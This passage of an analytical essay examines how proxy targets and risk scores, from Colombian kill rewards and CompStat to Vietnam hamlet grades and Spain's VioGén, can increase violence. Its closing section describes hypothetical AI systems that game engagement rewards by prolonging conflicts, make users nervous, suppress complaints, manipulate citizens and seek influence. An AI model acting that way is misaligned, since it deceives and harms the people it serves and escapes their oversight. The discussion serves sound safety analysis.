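In the formula, this effort grows smoothly with the reward, but fear and conscience can create a threshold. Suppose an officer wouldn't arrange a murder for anything worth less to him than ten days' leave, and he expects half of his false kills to pass as real. A 15-day reward is worth 7.5 days to him on average, which is too little for him to murder anyone, but a 30-day reward is worth 15 days, which is enough. A trial of the smaller reward would look safe, and might show some extra honest effort, but it wouldn't reveal that the larger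 reward leads to murder.

Killing guerrillas in combat also became harder during these years because they withdrew to more remote areas, while civilians were still easy to find. El Espectador quotes the court's president, Danilo Rojas Betancourth, as saying that the number of victims rose while guerrilla and paramilitary activity was falling. He said that in 2007 there were more than eight victims of false positives for every victim of the FARC's acts of war.

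### Colonels, generals and local courts

If the model is right, the rewards should have led to more murders where officers cared more about promotion and where courts were weaker. Acemoglu and colleagues tested both predictions with data from 893 municipalities covering 2000 to 2010.

The army added brigades faster than it could promote officers to general, so it put colonels in charge of many of them. Promotion to general is the hardest of a colonel's career. It requires 28 years of service, two postgraduate degrees and the approval of Congress, and there are far fewer posts at the top. A general already has that promotion. In one brigade under a colonel, the head of a special unit confessed to 57 false positives and said his superior wanted the brigade to top the national ranking for kills. After a general took over and investigated, reported kills fell from 181 a year to 60.

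The economists took their count of murders from CINEP, a Jesuit research centre that gathers press reports and accounts from clergy and other local sources. They took the number of guerrillas and paramilitaries whom government forces actually killed from a separate database, built largely on CINEP's data. To find out who commanded each brigade, they searched old versions of the army's website. They measured the weakness of local courts by the share of complaints against public officials between 1995 and 1999 that concerned court staff.

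The data show 0.022 murdered civilians per municipality per year before 2003. The rate rose more than ninefold, to 0.207, from 2003 to 2008, then fell to 0.008. Real combat kills fell from 1.27 to 0.87 between the first two periods. The army's official totals gave a far more favourable picture, implying that more than 50,000 guerrillas had died, been captured or laid down their arms between 2002 and 2007, although estimates put their fighting strength at about 15,000.

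The main test compares municipalities with each other, because a national rise in murders could have many causes. During the years of strong rewards, murders rose more where colonels led a larger share of the brigades, and more where the courts had been weak to begin with. Acemoglu and colleagues calculate that putting generals in charge everywhere would have reduced the number of murdered civilians by about 6%, or roughly 72 of the 1,181 in the data. Courts with no recorded inefficiency would have reduced it by about 9.5%, or roughly 112. Putting generals in charge would also have reduced the army's real combat kills by about 2%, while better courts would not have reduced them.

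These percentages are small because they leave out any effect the rewards had on all municipalities alike. The rewards applied everywhere at the same time, so the method counts such an effect as part of the national trend. The national figures suggest that the rewards themselves mattered much more.

### What supports the comparison and what could undermine it

Like the ShotSpotter study in Chicago, this difference-in-differences comparison depends on parallel trends. In 2002, the year before the period of strong rewards, places with more colonels or weaker courts showed no unusual rise. By 2009 the differences had disappeared, although colonels led more brigades than ever. This is evidence against the idea that colonels were simply less experienced or worse at controlling their troops.

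Where courts were weak, murders of civilians rose but real combat kills of guerrillas didn't. This helps rule out another explanation, that the civilians were accidental casualties of harder fighting, because harder fighting should also have killed more guerrillas.

Acemoglu and colleagues say that their estimates "do not correspond to causal effects", because something else may have changed in the same places at the same time. The army didn't assign colonels at random, although levels of conflict only weakly predicted where they served. The finding about colonels is also less robust than the finding about courts. It shrinks and loses statistical significance without the study's long list of control variables, and it shrinks by a third to a half when each municipality is given its own trend. Colonels led fewer than 1% of brigades in 2003 and 2004, so the comparison depends mostly on later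 years.

CINEP's data also omit many victims. It recorded 1,513 from 1988 to 2011, little more than half of the 2,702 that the court has since established for 2002 to 2008 alone. The study understates the importance of courts if priests and reporters missed more murders where courts were weak, and overstates the importance of rank if they missed more under generals.

### Did the rewards make Colombia more violent?

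Colombia became safer in some ways during these years. In the study's data, guerrilla attacks fell by about two-thirds from the period before 2003 to the period of strong rewards, and paramilitary attacks fell by about 60%. Supporters of Uribe's policy can fairly cite these figures, but the rewards were only one part of that policy. At the same time, the army was nearly tripling in size, the main paramilitary organisation was demobilising, and the guerrillas were retreating.

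Acemoglu and colleagues found no discernible improvement in security where more brigades were led by colonels, the officers with the strongest motive to earn the rewards. They estimate that moving from no colonels to all colonels changed the yearly chance of a guerrilla attack by somewhere between a fall of 3 percentage points and a rise of 6, so a modest benefit remains possible. The chance that government forces attacked an armed group fell by about 4 points, although the scheme was meant to make soldiers fight. The economists speculate that the murders destroyed trust in the army. They also found signs that courts got worse where colonels were in charge, as the model predicts, though this result depends partly on how they treat outliers.

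If murders had continued at the pre-2003 rate, the data would contain about 120 for the next six years, but they contain about 1,100. A larger army fighting harder would probably have killed more civilians even without rewards, so the rewards don't explain the whole difference. But if they caused even half of it, they would have had to prevent about 500 other civilian deaths in the same places to offset those killings, and the study found no sign of a benefit on that scale. Given the confessions, court rulings and statistics, the rewards very probably caused more civilian deaths than they prevented, even if the security policy as a whole made many Colombians safer.

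Other forces have used similar rewards. Acemoglu and colleagues quote a Philippine police officer who told Amnesty International that headquarters secretly paid 8,000 to 15,000 pesos (about $160 to $300) for each target killed in an anti-drug "encounter" and nothing for an arrest. In Vietnam, American commanders set quotas for enemy dead, and some units gave soldiers three days' leave for a confirmed kill. Soldiers there described the rule of thumb "If it's dead and Vietnamese, it's VC" (Viet Cong). Applying that rule to civilians who had died anyway falsified the record without adding to the deaths, but the reward did add to them when soldiers killed civilians to get the leave.

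### Lower crime on paper

Police commanders usually have the opposite target, a crime count that should fall. New York's police department introduced the best-known system, CompStat, in 1994. At regular meetings, senior managers question precinct commanders about their latest crime figures in front of colleagues, and poor figures can damage a career. Departments across the United States and abroad have copied it.

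A commander can improve crime figures by reducing crime or by recording less of it. John Eterno, a retired New York police captain, and Eli Silverman, a political scientist, surveyed retired senior officers in 2008 and describe the results in *The Crime Numbers Game* (2012). Of the 491 who replied, more than 100 said that pressure to cut crime had led to manipulated figures. Some described colleagues who looked up low prices for stolen goods to keep a theft below New York's $1,000 threshold for a serious offence. Others described visits to victims to persuade them not to file a complaint.

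The survey shows that the practice was familiar, but not how many reports it affected. Officers with a grievance may also have been more likely to reply. Adrian Schoolcraft, an officer in Brooklyn, secretly made recordings that gave more direct evidence. An internal police investigation later confirmed that his precinct had downgraded crimes or failed to record them.

Such manipulation predates CompStat and also occurs outside New York. In Washington, D.C., a new police chief took over in 1969 under White House pressure to reduce crime. Seidman and Couzens found that officers then valued a larger share of thefts at less than $50, the threshold for counting a theft in the national crime index. A 2014 *Los Angeles Times* investigation found that police in Los Angeles, which also uses CompStat, had recorded nearly 1,200 violent crimes as minor offences in one year. Inspectors in England and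 Wales estimated in *Crime-recording: making the victim count* (2014) that police failed to record 19% of the crimes reported to them, and 33% of violent ones. The inspectors blamed weak supervision and heavy workloads as well as pressure from targets.

New York's police replied that their audits found few errors and that the fall in crime was real. A committee of former federal prosecutors, appointed by the police commissioner, reported in 2013 that the audits were fairly thorough but could miss complaints that officers never wrote down. It concluded that misclassification might have had an appreciable effect on some crime figures.

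The evidence strongly supports the police on the long-term trend. In *The City That Became Safe* (2012), the criminologist Franklin Zimring checked police figures against records that precinct commanders don't control. Health department data confirmed the fall in murders, which was about 80% between 1990 and 2009, and insurance claims confirmed the fall in car thefts. Commanders may still have exaggerated the improvement in a given year.

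It is less clear whether CompStat caused the improvement. Mazerolle, Rombouts and McBroom (2007) found that reported crime fell in Queensland, Australia, after police adopted a version of it. But commanders under such a system are pressed to lower reported crime, so the study can't fully separate a real fall in crime from altered records. Murders are harder to hide, and Rosenfeld, Fornango and Baumer (2005), in *Did Ceasefire, Compstat, and Exile Reduce Homicide?*, found that New York's murder rate didn't fall significantly faster than that of other large cities after adjusting for differences between the cities. CompStat may have reduced murder somewhat or made no difference to it, but neither study suggests that it increased violence.

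### When a false record leads to violence

A false record becomes dangerous when someone uses it to decide whom to protect, such as when a police department decides where to send patrols. Suppose two precincts each have 100 assaults a month, but one records only 60 of them. A department that divides 100 patrols in proportion to the records would send 62.5 to the precinct that records every assault and 37.5 to the other. As in the earlier example of two districts, an imbalance of this size would probably cause few extra assaults, but it would cause many more if a precinct hid nearly all its violence and lost nearly all its patrols.

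False records can do more damage in the investigation of a particular attacker. Harold Hernandez, a retired New York detective, told the *Village Voice* in 2010 about a man whom police arrested in 2002 for a sexual assault in upper Manhattan. The man admitted to a series of earlier attacks nearby. According to Hernandez, officers had recorded those attacks as lesser offences such as trespassing, so detectives never saw a pattern and nobody warned local women. If his account is right, accurate reports might have led to an earlier arrest and spared some of the later victims, though one case can't show how often false records have this effect.

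Victims of domestic violence face a similar risk, because the same person may attack them again. If an officer records a beating as a dispute, the next officer who comes to the house may not know about the violence, and a court may lack the evidence to order the attacker to stay away. A victim whom the police have talked out of one complaint may not call again, which would lower the recorded count further while leaving the attacker free to continue.

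## Why a high risk score does not show which action will help

A police force could know exactly who is in the most danger and still act in a way that increases that danger, because a forecast of violence doesn't show what would prevent it. Police also need accurate records, since hidden crimes can leave victims unprotected.

### Risk and treatment effect

A risk score estimates a person's chance of being attacked in the coming year if the police do nothing, but the decision to act should depend on how much the action would change that chance. If p₀ is the chance without police action and p₁ is the chance with it, the person's *risk* is p₀ and the *treatment effect* is p₁ − p₀. The action protects the person if the treatment effect is negative and puts them in more danger if it is positive.

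Suppose the police have scored 200 people, who fall into two groups of 100, and have enough officers to visit only one group.

| | Attacked without visits | Attacked with visits | Treatment effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 20 | 24 | +4 |
| Group B | 10 | 5 | −5 |

Perhaps the attackers in Group A take revenge after a police visit, while those in Group B back off. With no visits, 30 people are attacked. The total rises to 34 if the police follow the scores and visit Group A, but falls to 25 if they visit Group B instead. Even though the scores are perfectly accurate, following them leads to more people being attacked than making no visits.

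A more accurate score can even increase the damage. If visits raised everyone's risk by a fifth, visiting 100 people at random would cause three extra attacks on average, while visiting Group A would cause four. If visits instead cut everyone's risk by a fifth, they would do the most good in Group A. Ranking people by risk therefore makes sense when an action is known to work and reduces risk by a similar proportion for everyone. Programmes often assume this without checking. Chicago's list of likely shooters and victims, for example, gave commanders names before anyone knew whether a visit would help.

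To measure a treatment effect, researchers need to compare people or places with similar risks, where only some received the action and the reason they received it was unrelated to their risk. During the Vietnam War, a rounding rule in a computer program accidentally made such a comparison possible.

### Security scores in Vietnam

The United States and South Vietnam set up the Hamlet Evaluation System in 1967 to track security in the countryside. At first, American advisers used their own judgement to grade each hamlet from A (very secure) to E (very insecure). Two studies in 1968 found that these grades didn't always match conditions in the hamlets, so the Americans hired a consulting firm to design a more objective version.

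In *Nation Building Through Foreign Intervention*, Dell and Querubin (2017) reconstructed this version from wartime computer tapes and manuals. From July 1969, advisers and their staff answered 169 monthly or quarterly questions about each hamlet's security, politics and economy. A mainframe computer sorted most of the questions into 19 topics. For each topic, it started with equal probabilities for all five grades and updated them after each answer using Bayes's rule. For instance, an answer twice as common in A hamlets as in B hamlets doubled the odds of an A over a B.

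The computer then gave an A five points, a B four and so on down to one for an E. It averaged the points, weighting each by its probability, and rounded the result to the nearest whole number. A hamlet with a 60% chance of an A and a 40% chance of a B averaged 4.6 on that topic, which became 5. One with a 45% chance of an A and a 55% chance of a B averaged 4.45, which became 4. The computer then combined the 19 rounded scores into one overall grade.

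Some of the details were arbitrary. For at least one topic, the designers got the probabilities by surveying field officers, whose answers varied widely. They threw out the most extreme answers and averaged the rest. Even so, large changes in a hamlet's score closely tracked changes in its actual security.

Military planners used a hamlet's overall grade as one of several factors in deciding where to bomb. More than half of the air attacks in South Vietnam were not based on current intelligence, and commanders planned most strikes in advance to fill a quota. They bombed insecure hamlets much more often than secure ones. In a given month, a hamlet that barely earned an A had about a 5% chance of a strike nearby, while one that fell just short of a D had a nearly 75% chance.

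The insecure hamlets had more insurgents to begin with, so Dell and Querubin compared hamlets just above and just below each cut-off, which were nearly identical except for the rounding. In the next quarter, the share of months with strikes was 5.4 percentage points higher in hamlets just below a cut-off, against an average of 28%. Nobody could have deliberately moved a hamlet across a cut-off, because the computer never printed the unrounded scores. During a trial in 1969, when the computer calculated grades but nobody sent them to planners, the cut-offs made no difference to the bombing. Dell and Querubin also found no sign that ground troops or aid teams used the grades directly.

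### What the bombing did

Bombing strengthened the insurgents, the Viet Cong. Compared with no strikes, the average level of bombing (a nearby strike in about one month in four) raised the chance that a village had an active guerrilla squad by 27 percentage points. The average chance was 38%. The same level of bombing raised the chance that the Viet Cong's political branch was active by 25 points, and the chance of a Viet Cong attack on local forces, officials or civilians in a given month by 9 points.

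These estimates are imprecise. Their standard errors imply 95% ranges of about 5 to 49 points for guerrilla squads and −1 to 18 points for attacks. The evidence that bombing helped the insurgents organise is therefore stronger than the evidence that it increased attacks.

Bombing also made a hamlet less secure, which lowered its next grade and made further bombing more likely. Planners who looked only at the grades would have seen dangerous hamlets becoming more dangerous, which might have seemed to justify the strikes.

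Advisers could have exaggerated insurgent activity to justify the bombing, but in surveys by Vietnamese interviewers, residents of hamlets just below the cut-offs also reported more Viet Cong terrorism. The insurgents don't seem to have simply moved in from elsewhere, since village squads consisted of local people and nearby places didn't become safer. The most likely explanation is anger at civilian deaths, though the loss of livelihoods may also have pushed people to join the insurgency.

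The finding applies to hamlets that planners bombed because of a slightly lower grade. It doesn't cover enemy bases that planners had good intelligence about and would have bombed whatever the grade. Bombardment also doesn't always have this effect. Dell and Querubin cite a study of Chechnya in which insurgent attacks fell substantially in villages that Russian forces had shelled.

They also compared hamlets on either side of a boundary between two military regions. The US Army relied on raids and heavy firepower on one side, while the Marines placed small units in villages and ran development projects on the other. The Viet Cong attacked hamlets on the Marines' side less often. Other differences between the two services may have contributed, but the result suggests that a low grade could have been a reason to send a different kind of help. The grade identified insecure hamlets reasonably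 well, but bombing them made them less secure, which is strong evidence that the intended effect was reversed.

### Arresting people who hit their partners

Police can test whether an action helps by choosing at random when to use it. In 1981, researchers in Minneapolis had officers respond to minor domestic assaults by advising the couple, separating them or arresting the suspect, with the response chosen at random. The researchers then interviewed the victims every two weeks for six months. Arrest reduced later violence by more than half. Iyengar (2007) notes in *Does the Certainty of Arrest Reduce Domestic Violence?* that a later analysis confirmed the benefit but found that most of it came in the first two weeks.

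Five further experiments in other cities had mixed results. Arrest consistently reduced repeat offending by suspects who had jobs, perhaps because they had more to lose. It did not reduce repeat offending by unemployed suspects, and in Milwaukee and Miami it roughly doubled it. A pooled analysis found a small benefit on average and confirmed the difference between employed and unemployed suspects.

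As in the example of Groups A and B, a score that ranked suspects by their chance of hitting someone again wouldn't show which of them an arrest would deter. If unemployed men were also more likely to reoffend, police who arrested only the suspects with the highest scores would arrest the men whom arrest made more violent.

The Milwaukee experiment ran from April 1987 to August 1988 and covered 1,200 cases, mostly assaults without injury. Officers telephoned the researchers, who opened a sealed envelope and told them whether to arrest or warn the suspect. The officers followed the instruction 98% of the time. They took two-thirds of the suspects to police headquarters and held some for about 4.5 hours and others for about 11. They warned the rest, who usually stayed at home with the victim. Prosecutors pursued only about 5% of the arrests.

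Twenty-three years after the experiment, researchers searched state and national death records for all 1,125 victims, about 90% of whom were women. TIME reports that 91 had died, 70 in the arrest group and 21 in the much smaller warning group. The death rate was 64% higher after an arrest (92.8 per 1,000 victims) than after a warning (56.6 per 1,000). At the lower rate, the arrest group would have had about 27 fewer deaths.

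Only three of the 91 deaths were murders, two in the arrest group and one in the warning group, so the murder rates were almost identical. Heart disease and other illnesses caused most of the deaths. The researchers suggested that seeing a partner arrested might cause lasting stress that damages health, but they did not measure stress. If arrest did shorten these victims' lives, that was a grave side effect, but it doesn't show that arrest led to more violence.

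The increase was concentrated among black victims, whose death rate was 98% higher after an arrest than after a warning. For white victims the difference was 9%, which could easily be due to chance. Among black victims with jobs, 14 of 125 died after an arrest and none of 67 after a warning. This difference could also be due to chance, because it comes from one of 22 comparisons between types of victim and suspect.

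Even the overall result is uncertain. The 95% range runs from 2% more deaths to 163% more. The groups also differed at the start, for example in how many suspects had jobs, although adjusting for those differences made the estimated effect larger. The researchers hadn't predicted the result, and they called for similar follow-ups in the other cities. Until those are done, the finding is a serious warning based on evidence from only one city.

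### Laws that require an arrest

Many American states passed laws before the later experiments were done, requiring officers to arrest anyone they had good reason to suspect of domestic assault instead of using their own judgement about whether to make an arrest. The states were encouraged by the Minneapolis result and by lawsuits against police who had failed to protect women.

A law can have effects that an experiment misses. Everyone in the Minneapolis experiment had already come to the attention of the police, and the public didn't know that officers were choosing arrest at random. Once victims know that a call will lead to an arrest, some may decide not to call. They may want the violence to stop without sending a partner to jail, fear revenge when he comes home a day later, or worry that officers will arrest them as well. Iyengar writes that in many areas women made up nearly 20% of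 domestic violence arrests, and that more than half of those women had previously been victims of partner violence.

Iyengar tested the effect of mandatory arrest laws using FBI homicide records from 1976 to 2003. She compared the change in killings by spouses and former spouses in states that passed the laws with the change elsewhere. These killings rose by 54% under the laws, or by about 35% when she used a statistical model designed for counts. Killings by strangers, friends and colleagues didn't change significantly, which suggests that the states weren't simply becoming more violent.

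She couldn't observe whether victims had stopped calling the police, so she looked at killings within families, where many of the victims were children. Teachers and doctors often report child abuse, so a victim's reluctance to call should matter less. Family killings fell by about 42% under the laws, as her explanation predicts. But for school-age children, she estimated a fall of nearly 75%. It seems unlikely that an arrest law prevented three-quarters of these killings, so the comparison may have picked up the effect of something else.

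In 2019, Chin and Cunningham repeated this kind of comparison after updating the classification of each state's law. They found no evidence that mandatory arrest laws had increased killings by partners. They did find some evidence that killings of current and former spouses fell under laws that allowed officers to make an arrest but did not require it. *Warrantless arrest laws for domestic violence* (Dasgupta and Pacheco, 2016) also found no significant direct link between these laws and domestic homicides.

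Mandatory arrest laws are hard to classify. Iyengar counted 14 states, plus the District of Columbia, with such laws. *Laws Enacted Will Stay Enacted* (2026) counts 29 plus the District, but only 16 of these require at least one arrest whatever the circumstances. Newer laws may explain some of the difference between the counts. Still, when killings are rare, a study that misclassifies a few states can easily reach the wrong answer.

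The article describes a consensus among scholars and activists that these laws do more harm than good. That may be right if the harm includes arrests of victims, but the claim that the laws cause more killings now rests on a disputed result. Revenge by abusers is still a reasonable worry. In *Exposure Reduction or Retaliation?*, Dugan, Nagin and Rosenfeld studied services and policies against domestic violence in 48 large American cities from 1976 to 1996. Several were associated with fewer killings by partners and others with more, perhaps because some interventions provoke an abuser without keeping him away from the victim.

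### Low scores in Spain

A score can also do harm by directing help away from someone. Since 2007, police in most of Spain have used a system called VioGén to decide how much protection to give women who report abuse by a partner or former partner. An officer answers 35 questions, such as whether the violence has escalated in the past six months and whether the woman has said she wants to leave. The software calculates a risk level from the answers. Police guard a woman around the clock if she is rated at the highest level, while women at the lowest levels mainly get follow-up calls.

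The New York Times' *An algorithm told police she was safe. Then her husband killed her* (2024) reports that current or former partners had killed 247 women after a VioGén assessment. The government wouldn't release their risk levels, but the newspaper found 98 of the women in reports by a judicial agency. VioGén had rated 55 of those 98 women as "negligible" or "low" risk.

Stefany González Escarraman went to the police near Seville in 2016 after her husband punched and choked her. VioGén rated her risk as negligible. The next day a judge refused her a restraining order, citing the rating and her husband's lack of a criminal record. About a month later he stabbed her to death. In 2020 her family won a case against the state for failing to assess the danger properly and protect her.

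Officers can override the software, but they accept its rating about 95% of the time. The answers they enter may also be incomplete, because a frightened, ashamed or exhausted woman may leave things out and a busy officer may not speak to the neighbours. AlgorithmWatch's *In Spain, the VioGén algorithm attempts to forecast gender violence* adds that some victims' organisations reject the idea of a low rating. They argue that an abuser may see a report to the police as a challenge, so the woman's risk may rise just as the officer is measuring it.

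Outsiders have struggled to check VioGén. In 2018 the Interior Ministry didn't approve a proposal for a free and confidential audit by Eticas, an organisation that studies the social effects of technology. Eticas then carried out its own, using public records and interviews with survivors. According to BBC's *Police algorithm said Lina was at 'medium' risk. Then she was killed*, the audit identified 71 women killed between 2003 and 2021 who had previously reported abuse. Those in VioGén had ratings of "negligible" or "medium". Juan José López-Ossorio, who helped create the system and heads the ministry's research on gender violence, dismissed the audit because Eticas had no access to VioGén's data. The lack of access does limit the audit's conclusions, but the ministry had withheld the data.

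The ministry also objects to judging VioGén by the ratings of women who died. Some of the killings happened more than a year after the first assessment, and in others the killer was a different partner. It points out that only about 0.03% of the 814,000 women in the system had been killed, which makes these deaths very hard to predict.

The arithmetic supports the ministry on this point. About 83% of the women with active cases in 2024 had low risk ratings, so this group could contain most of the deaths even if the ratings were informative. The ministry's figure implies about three killings among 10,000 women. If the shares in the newspaper's sample hold, fewer than two would be among the 8,300 women with low ratings, and more than one among the other 1,700. By this rough estimate, women with higher ratings were nearly four times as likely to be killed, despite their extra protection. The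 police would still have to guard all 8,300 women with low ratings to reach the two or so who would otherwise be killed.

### Would the women have been safer without it?

VioGén replaced the judgement of individual officers, some of whom had little experience of domestic violence. Police would have had to ration protection even without VioGén. Seville gets about 20 new cases a day, and in some places one officer is responsible for more than 100 victims. A woman whom VioGén rated low risk might have received no more help from an overworked officer relying on instinct.

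Government figures show that repeat attacks have fallen from 40% of cases to 15% since 2007. López-Ossorio says there would be more killings without the system. The fall doesn't show how much the scores helped, because Spain also passed a major law against gender violence in 2004 and changed how police and courts handle these cases. Women who lost faith in the police may also have stopped reporting new attacks, which would lower the figure.

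For some women, the score may well have made things worse. In Escarraman's case, the judge gave the score as a reason for refusing protection. Without it, she might have got the restraining order, but an order might not have saved her. VioGén rated Lobna Hemid as low risk in January 2022, and she got a restraining order a few days later. Her husband moved to within 500 metres of her home and killed her that February. Her brother-in-law said that when he asked her lawyer for help, he heard that the police would do nothing because of the low score.

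Protection can achieve a lot even when risk is low. A cheap measure could help a woman at moderate risk more than an extra patrol would help one who already has guards. In January 2025, a woman called Lina told police in Benalmádena that her former partner was threatening her. VioGén rated her risk as medium, which meant an officer would check on her within 30 days. A court refused her a restraining order. Three weeks later, her former partner allegedly let himself in with his key and started the fire that killed her. Her cousin told the BBC that Lina had wanted to change her locks. A new lock might have helped her more than a higher score, but VioGén doesn't estimate the benefit of each measure.

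Nobody has shown that VioGén increased violence against women overall, and it may well have reduced it. Researchers could learn more by comparing women just above and just below the cut-off between two risk levels, as Dell and Querubin did with hamlets, but the ministry has rarely given academics access to the data. Juan José Medina, a criminologist at the University of Seville, told the BBC that there are no good answers about how police use the tool to make decisions.

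Spain has since revised the system. The new software, VioGén-2, started running in October 2024 (Ministry of Territorial Policy, *The new protocol adapts the operating procedure to the dynamics*, 2025), and new rules followed in summer 2025. The Interior Ministry's *Instrucción 1/2025* (2025) abolishes the "negligible" risk level and leaves four: low, medium, high and extreme. Officers may raise a rating but not lower it. They must reassess an active case within 72 hours at extreme risk, 7 days at high risk and 30 days at medium risk. At low risk, the limit is 60 days if a court order is in force and 90 days if not.

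The software also warns judges separately about cases that could turn lethal, and officers must tell each woman her risk level and the main reasons for it. These changes address some of the earlier failures, particularly the false reassurance of a "negligible" rating. But each level still has its own compulsory measures, so protection depends mainly on risk.

In March 2026, Madrid's regional government asked the national government to review the ratings (Comunidad de Madrid, 2026). Three of the last four women allegedly killed by partners or former partners in the region since October 2025 had been rated "low" risk. Four cases are too few to show that the new version is worse. If 56% of the women killed still had low ratings, as in the newspaper's sample, and police had assessed all four women, at least three would have had low ratings about 40% of the time by chance. Even a correct rating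 is of little use if the protection it triggers doesn't work, and the region also reported that one in three local women in the national scheme of tracking bracelets for abusers had experienced problems with it.

### False alarms and a crisp packet in Baltimore

Critics of VioGén worry that it misses danger. A system can also trigger an aggressive response to people who pose no threat. On 20 October 2025, an AI camera system at a high school in Baltimore County, Maryland, mistook a 16-year-old student's crisp packet for a gun. Armed police handcuffed and searched him. The principal later told parents that school security staff had checked the image and cancelled the alert. She did not know this when she contacted the school's police officer, who called for support.

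Unlike the gunshot sensors in Chicago, these cameras look for a weapon before anyone fires it. That could save lives, but guns are very rare among the things students carry. The *base rate*, or how common something is in the whole group being checked, strongly affects how many alerts are false.

Imagine a school district whose cameras get a clear view of an object in someone's hand 100,000 times a day, or 18 million times in a school year of 180 days. In 20 of those views, the object is a gun. The software detects 95% of guns and mistakes only one in every 100,000 harmless objects for a gun. The district then gets 19 correct alerts a year and about 180 false ones:

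share of alerts that are correct = 19 ÷ (19 + 180) ≈ 10%

The software is right about harmless objects 99.999% of the time, but nine out of ten alerts are false. If guns were ten times rarer, about 99% of alerts would be false. A human reviewer who dismissed nine in ten of the false alerts and no real ones would cut the total to 18 false alerts and 19 correct ones. In Baltimore County, the reviewers caught the mistake, but their decision didn't stop the police response.

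Even a correct alert doesn't show that sending armed officers is the best response. Suppose one in 1,000 armed stops of an unarmed student ends with someone seriously injured. Without human review, the 180 false alerts a year would cause one serious injury about every five and a half years on average. To make up for this, the responses to the 19 real guns a year would have to prevent at least one serious injury for about every 105 guns. They would easily do so if many of the students with guns intended to shoot someone, but they might not if nearly all of those students would have put the gun away and gone home, or if the arrival of armed officers sometimes started a shooting.

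The student in Baltimore County wasn't shot, so his treatment was a harmful side effect, but it doesn't show that the cameras increased violence. To find out whether they do, a school district would have to count both the guns its cameras detect and the injuries during police responses, and estimate how many shootings those responses prevented.

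## AI systems that could learn to prolong the conflicts they are meant to settle

The cameras in Baltimore County only raised an alert, and people decided what to do about it. A program trained by *reinforcement learning* develops its own strategy. It tries different actions, receives a numerical reward for the results, and gradually favours the actions that earn more. The designers choose the reward, but the program may find a way of earning it that they never considered. If the reward is a poor proxy for peace, the program could in principle learn to keep a conflict going.

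### The Corrupt Mediator

*TASRA* (Critch and Russell, 2023), a paper on how AI could harm whole societies, includes a thought experiment called "The Corrupt Mediator", about AI that learns to prolong the conflicts it is meant to settle. The company, software and wars in the story are invented.

In one scenario, a company sells software that helps large institutions manage the large volume of messages in a negotiation. Neighbouring governments begin to use it to negotiate laws and treaties. The company trains the software to increase user engagement, as a proxy for good performance. The software learns to settle small disputes, which relieves the individual officials involved, while making the agreements between their governments more and more complex. The governments come to depend on it to handle foreign affairs. Trade then declines, and no country can reverse the decline through its own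 negotiations. Wars gradually become more frequent because states have less reason to cooperate.

The first two steps are plausible. The first requires governments on both sides to trust the software with real negotiations, which they might do if it saved their officials time. The second requires the company to reward usage instead of, say, whether a treaty still holds after ten years. The company can measure usage every day, but wars are rare, so it has much the same reason to use a proxy as a police department that ranks streets by assaults instead of murders.

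The third step is harder, because the software can learn that complicated agreements bring it extra work only if it is rewarded for work that arrives months later. If the company rewarded it only for the current session, it would learn to please the officials in that session and would complicate their treaties only by accident. But the company could unintentionally reward the long-term effect by running several versions side by side and keeping the one with the most use after a year. In another of Critch and Russell's stories, an automated testing system finds a similar strategy while trying settings that might attract more users.

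The fourth step, dependence, happens only if officials lose the skill or the time to simplify the agreements themselves and no rival company offers a tool to do it for them. Critch and Russell don't argue for the last two steps, that complicated agreements reduce trade and that states with less to gain from cooperation fight more often. Governments might also notice that trade was failing and send diplomats to talk without the software. Even if each of the six steps were 80% likely given the ones before it, all six would happen only about a quarter of the time.

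### Racketeering

Critch and Russell call the mediator's behaviour *racketeering*. A system whose reward increases with use may learn to create new problems for its users so that they rely on it more. For example, it might weaken their abilities or raise what other people expect of them. Unlike a gangster who sells protection from his own thugs, software could do this without understanding what it is doing, as long as training favours whatever increases use.

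They distinguish this from deception, in which a system tricks users into thinking it is more helpful than it is, whereas a racketeering system may be very good at solving each problem. In a companion story, an email assistant drafts replies and privately explains its reasons. When Julia invites the user to a party, the assistant suggests asking to arrive late without mentioning an earlier plan with Kevin, because Julia might be jealous or offended. Users accept more drafts when the explanations make them nervous, so the assistant learns to make them nervous. Over the years people become more secretive and easier to offend, and each awkward message gives them another reason to want help.

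This could increase violence even if the software handles every dispute well. Suppose two countries have 100 disputes, and each dispute leads on average to r new ones, which can lead to more. The expected total is then 100 ÷ (1 − r). Without software, r is 0.2 and 3% of disputes turn violent. Tool A and Tool B both cut that risk to 1%, but Tool A leaves r at 0.2, while Tool B writes complicated settlements that raise it to 0.8. The expected number of violent disputes is therefore 3.75 without software, 1.25 with Tool A and 5 with Tool B.

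| | Disputes in total | Share that turn violent | Violent clashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| No software | 125 | 3% | 3.75 |
| Tool A | 125 | 1% | 1.25 |
| Tool B | 500 | 1% | 5 |

There are more clashes with Tool B than with no software, but a company that went by usage would keep it because it gets four times as much use as Tool A. An evaluator who compared single disputes would also approve, because each one is two-thirds less likely to turn violent than it would be without software. To detect the increase in clashes, the evaluator would have to compare pairs of countries over several years and count all the clashes between them.

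Whether a system would engage in racketeering depends on its objective. Critch and Russell note that racketeering would be a poor strategy for a system designed to learn what its user wants and help them get it. Such a system could still go wrong if its designers made false assumptions about the user, or if it changed what the user wanted.

### Reducing reported crime or preventing it

In *What failure looks like*, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano (2019) makes a broader argument, not tied to any one product, about goals that are easy to measure and goals that are not. For example, reducing reported crimes is easier to measure than actually preventing crime. A program can learn to persuade Bob to vote for Alice by trying many messages and seeing which ones work, but it can't learn in this way to help Bob decide whether he should vote for her, because nobody can quickly score the result.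 Machine learning makes trial and error far more powerful, so Christiano expects the gap between progress on easy-to-measure goals and progress on other goals to widen.

In his scenario, law enforcement systems reduce complaints and make people report feeling safer. Eventually they achieve this by suppressing complaints, hiding police failures and manipulating citizens. People correct the proxies until the systems become too complicated for them to follow. New York police commanders were already suppressing complaints on a small scale when they sent officers to talk victims out of filing them.

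This part of the argument gives more direct reason to expect false security than violence, because hiding crimes doesn't by itself add violence. In the discussion below his essay, Christiano wrote that even in this scenario, developers could probably build systems that avoid killing people. He expects widespread destruction in the essay's second scenario, perhaps starting during a war or a natural disaster, but there the systems seek influence for themselves. He adds that there is no clear distinction between such systems and ones whose proxy has failed completely.

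The objection that people notice when optimisation gives a foolish answer is strongest when the answer is plainly absurd. *Critiquing "What failure looks like"* offers the example of George Dantzig, who invented an efficient method for solving a large class of planning problems in the 1940s and later had a computer use it to plan his diet. The first plan included 500 gallons of vinegar. After he took vinegar off the list of foods, the next plan included 200 bouillon cubes a day. Several more attempts failed, and he settled for a common-sense diet. Dantzig could see that the plans were absurd before he ate anything, but a police chief has less reason to question a fall in reported crime, because it looks like good news.

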